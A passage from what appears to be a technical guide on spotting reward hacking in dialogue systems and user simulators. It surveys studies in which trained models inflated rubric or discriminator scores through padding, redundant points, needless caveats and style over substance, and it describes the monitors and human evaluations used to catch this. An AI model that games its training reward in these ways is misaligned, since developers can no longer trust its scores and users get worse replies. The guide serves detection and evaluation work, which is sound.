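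Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be calculated from the model's own probabilities alone. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrank as the model learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. In the runs with the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' scores peaked, whereas the training reward was highest at or near the end. For a dialogue system, a written description of a good reply could replace the rubric.

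Length and repetition are easy to measure, and tracking them would have revealed both the exploits Gandhi and colleagues describe and the case where a user simulator learned to fool a fixed discriminator within 75 steps. The developer should record the average and spread of reply lengths, how often replies repeat earlier turns, and how many words they copy from the context.

To see whether the system has settled on a few safe replies, the developer can count the different replies and opening phrases it uses across contexts, then compare those counts with the counts for human replies to the same contexts. The developer can also check whether individual traits vary less, as several did after training on the sixteen-trait score.

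A few people should regularly read a small sample of replies. They can compare pairs from the current and original systems without knowing which is which. For each pair, they can judge separately which reply fits the conversation better and which sounds more human. With 100 comparisons, chance can move the result by about ten percentage points either way. Someone who reads only 20 replies has a 36% chance of not seeing a fault that affects one reply in twenty.

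| Measurement | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second scorer | Falls or levels off while the reward rises | Weaknesses that both scorers share |
| Likelihood of human replies | Falls steadily | Bad replies that the system actually sends |
| Length and repetition | Move away from the human range | Short, varied replies that ignore the context |
| Variety across contexts | Falls below human variety | Varied replies sent to the wrong people |
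| Human samples | Lower ratings for fit or naturalness | Rare faults and small declines |

### Looking at the reward's components

When a reward is a sum of several scores, the developer should plot each score separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that in a weighted sum, a reply can miss the most important criterion and make up the points by meeting easier ones. Suppose a user asks how to save a soup, and the reward gives 4 points for a workable fix, 3 for casual wording and 3 for using fewer than 20 words. "Oh no lol, I do that all the time" earns 6 points with no help in it, while a long, formal reply with good advice earns 4.

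Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, used separate scores to find out which qualities were being traded away during training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model on rubrics and sorted the criteria into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising, but the communication style score stopped improving. After they removed the part of the style score that was predictable from other groups' scores, the remainder clearly fell.

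The replies showed that this happened because the model was listing irrelevant or redundant points to meet more criteria. When Xia and colleagues scored the conciseness criteria separately, that score fell steadily too. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a separate chat benchmark, peaked at 70.8 and averaged 67.4 late in training. Comparing replies within each group and then weighting the groups equally raised the late average to 72.5.

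For a human-similarity reward, a warning sign would be scores for tone, length and casing that rise while the score for fit stays flat or falls.

A single discriminator or judge has no components to plot, but the developer can test it by altering the system's replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which compare how much a score changes when the formatting changes and when the meaning is damaged. For dialogue, the developer could swap the system's replies among contexts at every checkpoint and score them again. If swapping lowers the score by less as training continues, more of the reward is coming from features unrelated to the context.

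### Automated detectors

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an LLM agent that reads a run's logs to find where gaming starts. The agent receives the prompts, replies, total scores and rubrics, but not the hidden bonus. It compares early replies with late ones, proposes a habit that might explain the rising score, counts how often the habit occurs, and then narrows down when the habit began. The best version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. But the test was easier than real use, because each run contained only one planted bias and a real judge may have several.

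*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) inspects a model after training. It trains a new scorer to tell the trained model's replies from the original model's, which shows what the training rewarded in practice. It then splits the scorer's output into features that people can interpret. In one test it found 22 suspicious features, including padding, restatement and needless caveats.

In three tests, the method gave a randomly chosen gamed reply a higher suspicion score than a clean one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% when the original reward was the warning sign. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming, so it works best for exploits the developer already suspects, and by the time the method can be used, the developer has paid for the whole run.

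### When to stop

Before training, the developer should score the original system several times on different samples of replies to see how much the second score varies by chance. A reasonable rule is to pause the run when the second score is further below its best value than that at two checkpoints in a row, while the reward is still rising. People then compare replies from the current system with those from the checkpoint that had the best second score. If they confirm the decline, the developer goes back to that checkpoint. A sudden loss of variety, or the same reply turning up in unrelated conversations, is reason enough to pause at once.

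The checkpoints being compared should include the original system. Gandhi and colleagues report win rates only before and after training, so it is unclear whether their judge-trained models ever improved. If they did not, the original system was the best checkpoint.

Using the second scorer to choose among twenty checkpoints optimizes only weakly for its ratings. But if the developer keeps revising the reward and restarting training until those ratings are acceptable, the developer is optimizing for the second scorer too and needs a new one for the next run.

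## Checking the finished system

When training ends, the developer has the score used as the reward and usually a second score that helped to choose the checkpoint. Neither is good evidence that the system improved, because training pushed up the first and the developer chose the checkpoint partly for its second. The remaining checks take increasing effort, and a system that fails an early one doesn't need the later ones. The easiest is to compare automatic scores with those of real people. Judging whole conversations requires a good judge, and blind comparisons require hundreds of human judgments. For user simulators, the most demanding check is to train an assistant against the simulator and then test that assistant on people.

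### Calibrating the score

A likeness score of 0.6 means little until the developer knows what real people would score. Hathidara and colleagues built a comparison with real people into MirrorBench. They took 795 real conversations from four public collections and had language models replay the user's side, guided by a summary of what the user wanted. An LLM judge rated how similar each simulated user was to the real one, chose which of the two sounded more human, and decided whether the simulated user met a written description of human behaviour.

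Two controls test the judge itself. In the human-human control, the judge compares a real conversation with an identical copy. In the proxy-proxy control, it does the same with a simulated conversation ("proxy" here means the user simulator). A sound judge should rate identical conversations as fully similar and choose each of them half the time. MirrorBench then rescales the simulator's win rate for sounding human:

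calibrated score = (win rate − proxy-proxy result) / (human-human result − proxy-proxy result)

Values are clipped to the range 0 to 1. This formula is unreliable with a fair judge, because both controls score near 0.5 and the denominator is close to zero. If the controls are 0.51 and 0.49, a win rate of 0.48 becomes 0 and one of 0.52 becomes 1. Reporting the raw win rate next to both controls is safer.

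Comparing a conversation with itself also doesn't show how much real people differ from one another. The developer can measure this by scoring one group of people against another. The *ConvApparel* team did so with shoppers and found no statistically detectable difference between the groups' behaviour. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled those people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the people scored 92.7 against one another, so the gap to close is about 17 points rather than the 24 between the simulator and a perfect score.

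### Comparing vocabulary with people's

MirrorBench also measures lexical diversity, which is how varied a user's words are. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window of 50 words along the text and averages the share of different words in each window. HD-D is the share of different words to expect in a random sample of 42 words from the text. Yule's K measures repetition:

K = 10,000 × (sum of i² × V_i − N) / N²

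where N is the number of words and V_i is the number of different words that occur exactly i times. In "ok ok ok sure", one word occurs three times and another once, so the sum is 9 + 1 = 10 and K is 10,000 × (10 − 4)/16 = 3,750. Four different words give a sum of 4 and a K of 0. Such short texts make all three measures erratic, so Hathidara and colleagues join a user's messages together before measuring them.

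MirrorBench subtracts the human average from each word-variety score and divides by the human standard deviation. A result of 0 matches the human average, and both too much and too little variety count as mismatches. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats more variety as better. That did no harm in its experiment, where the simulators used at most 1,034 different words and people used 1,360. But in one of MirrorBench's datasets, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 used more varied words than real users, and SAGE's rule would have rewarded them for it.

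The judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet as the most human-like simulators overall. But in a collection of search queries with clarifying questions, every simulator, including these two, used a less varied vocabulary than real users. These measurements are rough because the human texts in that collection are very short. The result shows that a judge can approve a simulator that differs measurably from people, though a difference in vocabulary doesn't make a reply bad.

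### Changing the judge

When GPT-4o played the user in MirrorBench, its score for similarity to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and was highest when GPT-4o judged itself. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also chose it as more human than the real users, while Claude and Gemini did not. Repeating the runs or changing the assistant made much less difference than changing the judge.

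Rankings can also reverse when the evaluation method changes. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted gpt-4o-mini with small models trained on a telecommunications company's technical-support chats. When gpt-4o-mini judged single customer messages, it ranked its own first and those of a small Gemma model last. Classifiers trained to detect simulated messages gave the opposite order, with 64% accuracy for Gemma and 93% for gpt-4o-mini. Part of the reversal may be legitimate, because the judge was rating qualities such as coherence and the classifiers were not, but Veyret and colleagues also suspect that the judge favoured its own writing.

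Even a single judge can rank systems differently depending on the question. On one collection, Claude 4 Sonnet rated GPT-4o as more similar to the real users than Claude itself, by 0.554 to 0.446. When asked which user sounded more human, it gave Claude a win rate of 0.652 and GPT-4o 0.499. A developer should therefore use several judges, including some unrelated to the system and to the scorer used in training. The same caution applies to detectors, because their scores can depend on which simulator they were trained on. In the ConvApparel experiments, a detector trained on one simulator gave a second simulator's conversations an average human score of 0.963, while a detector trained on the second simulator gave them 0.

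### Judging conversation by conversation

A system can have good average scores even if none of its conversations is good. In this invented example, a judge scores conversations with two systems on style and substance, each from 0 to 10, and a conversation counts as good if it scores at least 7 on both.

| Conversation | System A: style | System A: substance | System B: style | System B: substance |
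|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salty soup | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Late train | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Failed exam | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Dinner plans | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | **8** | **8** | **8** | **8** |
| **Conversations that pass** | | **0 of 4** | | **4 of 4** |

Separate pass rates have the same problem. If 70% of conversations pass on style and 60% pass on substance, the share that pass on both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The developer has to check each conversation for both qualities and count the ones that pass on both.

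Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that averages can miss many faults. They replayed real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on things like web apps and games, and planted ten kinds of fault in the simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Sets of scores from four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten.

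One fault, which made simulated users leave too early, improved the averages. The simulator normally wrote more messages per session than real users, so shorter sessions brought its totals closer to human ones. In the test where simulated users approved broken work, the best of the team's own population-level scores could distinguish the faulty group from a sound one only when all of the users did so, not when half did.

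The team also checked each replay against the original user's goal, requirements and manner. This check is more direct but noisy. When the simulated user pursued the wrong goal, the sound replay scored higher than the faulty one in about 70% of pairs. When scores were averaged over 100 sessions, the sound replays scored higher in all 200 random draws. The complete set of scores detected all ten faults, but the team had designed it after seeing which faults the older scores missed, so new faults would be a harder test.

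### Asking people two separate questions

Human judges rely heavily on style, so a developer who asks them only which reply is more human may learn little about substance. In MirrorBench, for example, when the user simulators received only a short topic instead of a full account of what the user wanted, Claude's win rate for sounding human rose from 0.62 to 0.84 on one collection, while its similarity to the real user fell slightly, from 0.213 to 0.189. In another collection, a real user had asked a logic puzzle about whether Joe was faster than Mark. GPT-4o, given only the topic, asked a different question that people also ask, whether Usain Bolt or a cheetah was faster.

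Raters should see the conversation so far and two replies in random order, without knowing the source of either. They should judge separately which reply is more human and which is better. "Better" needs a definition, which could be "more useful to the person asking" for an assistant and "closer to what this user was trying to do" for a simulator.

People's ratings of how human a response seems often differ from their ratings of its quality. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They found the AI's direct answers less human in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Veyret and colleagues had 16 volunteers compare whole support conversations for realism and for the customer's coherence. The volunteers ranked gpt-4o-mini last of five on realism but third on coherence, close behind real customers and ahead of two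 other models.

Both studies asked the two questions together, so one answer may have influenced the other. This is a concern because annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) tended to prefer human text when they could clearly identify it, and machine text otherwise. Assigning each question to a different group of raters avoids the problem.

### How many judgments are enough

For a win rate p based on n independent judgments, the 95% margin of error is approximately

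margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p near one half, 600 judgments give a margin of 4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many judgments.

Judgments are not independent when several raters judge the same item, because an unusually good or bad reply affects all their answers. If m people judge each item and their answers have a correlation of r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

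Suppose ten people judge each of 60 items and r is 0.2. The 600 judgments are then worth about 214 independent ones.

| Judgments | Margin if independent | Margin with ten raters per item and r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 16.4 points |
| 600 | 4.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 2,400 | 2.0 points | 3.3 points |

Adding raters to the same items soon stops helping. At this correlation, 100 people judging one reply provide about as much information as five independent judgments, so the money is better spent on more conversations. The human test of Turing-RL had margins of error of up to 6.1 points on 600 choices, about what 260 independent judgments would give. Collecting several judgments from the same rater can also reduce how much information each one adds.

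A few votes are enough to detect a large difference. Veyret and colleagues collected only 333, or about 33 for each pair of contestants, but gpt-4o-mini came last on realism in practically every random resample of them. Showing that a simulator matches people takes many more votes. A result of 50% from 100 independent judgments is compatible with a true value anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the developer decides in advance that 45% to 55% counts as a match, the whole interval has to fall within that range. With 600 independent judgments, it does so only if the result is within about one point of 50%.

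### Testing reactions that style cannot supply

A simulator can write like a customer without reacting to events as a customer would. ConvApparel tested this with two shopping assistants, a helpful one and a bad one that misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched poorly. It randomly assigned 80% of shopping tasks to the helpful assistant and the rest to the bad one, collecting 4,146 conversations from 897 people. Reported frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, while satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23, respectively.

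The team then tried three simulators on both assistants, running 300 conversations for each pairing. One simulator followed a prompt, another received examples of similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was a Gemini model trained on the human conversations. For the key test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good assistant.

The prompted simulator remained unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two simulators became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had. A trained discriminator could not have revealed this difference, because it identified nearly all the simulated conversations as simulated and gave them an average human score of 0.004.

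An LLM judge rated the shoppers' frustration, and its ratings correlated at only about 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports, although human observers did no better. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. The experiment covered one kind of bad assistant in one kind of shop, so a developer should also test other failures, such as an assistant that repeats itself or forgets what the user said.

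The customer-service study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues also scores style and reactions separately. Of the sixteen simulators it compared in detail, Qwen3-235B came closest to people in communication style, scoring 60.8 out of 100, but it had the second-lowest score for reactions to the assistant's errors, at 56.3. GPT-5.1 did best on reactions, at 88.1, but scored only 47.3 for style. Many of these measurements came from simple word lists and text patterns, so even the score for reactions depends partly on wording.

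For an assistant, the developer needs a different test, such as changing one fact in the conversation and checking whether the advice changes. If the person with the salty soup adds that there is no broth in the house, a useful assistant stops recommending broth. A system that only imitates human style would still reply, "Oh no lol, I do that all the time."

### Measuring what a simulator is good for

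The most direct test of a simulator built for training is whether assistants trained with it serve people better. Suh, Raj and colleagues ran this test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026). They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model trained on real users' messages to chatbots.

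Next, 283 participants each worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. They chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns. Each pair of assistants was compared at least 450 times. The intervals come from resampling whole conversations, so choices within one conversation aren't treated as independent.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
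|---|---|---|
| Trained with the prompted simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator built on real messages vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the simulator built on real messages vs trained with the prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

People noticed no clear improvement in the assistant trained with the prompted simulator, even though its score from LLM judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. Suh and colleagues also ran a cheaper check that would have warned of this. They paired the same assistant with the simulator built on real messages, and it scored 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator.

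Adding human habits to the simulator's prompt did little to improve the assistant trained with it. One version of the prompted simulator started from real users' opening messages, and another added random personas, including an impatient user and one who misspelled about one word in five. In an automatic test on real tasks, the assistant trained with the personas beat the one trained without them 51.0% of the time, with a margin of 2.8 points. How closely a simulator matched people's capitalization and word length was also unrelated to its assistant's quality. How closely it matched the meaning and length of their messages, and the point at which they stopped, was more closely related to the assistant's quality, though this pattern comes from only a handful of simulators.

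This test is expensive, since each training run took about 600 hours of GPU time and each participant received $10. It also covered only small assistants, and the tests with people covered only writing tasks. A simulator's usefulness also depends on its purpose. Shea and colleagues counted the distinct errors that simulated and real customers exposed in a sales assistant. Their simulator exposed 38.6 on average, while people exposed 14.0. This makes the simulator valuable for finding faults, but the result is no evidence that it behaves like a customer.

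### Reaching a diagnosis

The table compares the trained system with the same system before training. In each row, the training score has risen.

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| New judges and blind raters find the replies neither more human nor better | Gamed, probably through a weakness of the training scorer |
| Raters find an assistant's replies more human, but they are no more useful and ignore changed facts | Gamed through style |
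| A simulator passes as human but stays patient with a bad assistant when real users would not | Gamed through style |
| Raters choose a simulator over real users much more than half the time, and before training the rate was closer to half | Gamed, because the aim was to match people |
| Raters find an assistant's replies more useful but no more human | Improved, since likeness was only a means |
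| More conversations pass on both style and substance, and the tests of reactions also improve | Improved |
| Average style and substance rise, but no more conversations pass on both | Undecided until people read the conversations that fail |
| Judges disagree about the direction of the change, or the margin of error covers both a useful gain and a loss | Undecided until the developer collects more judgments on new conversations |
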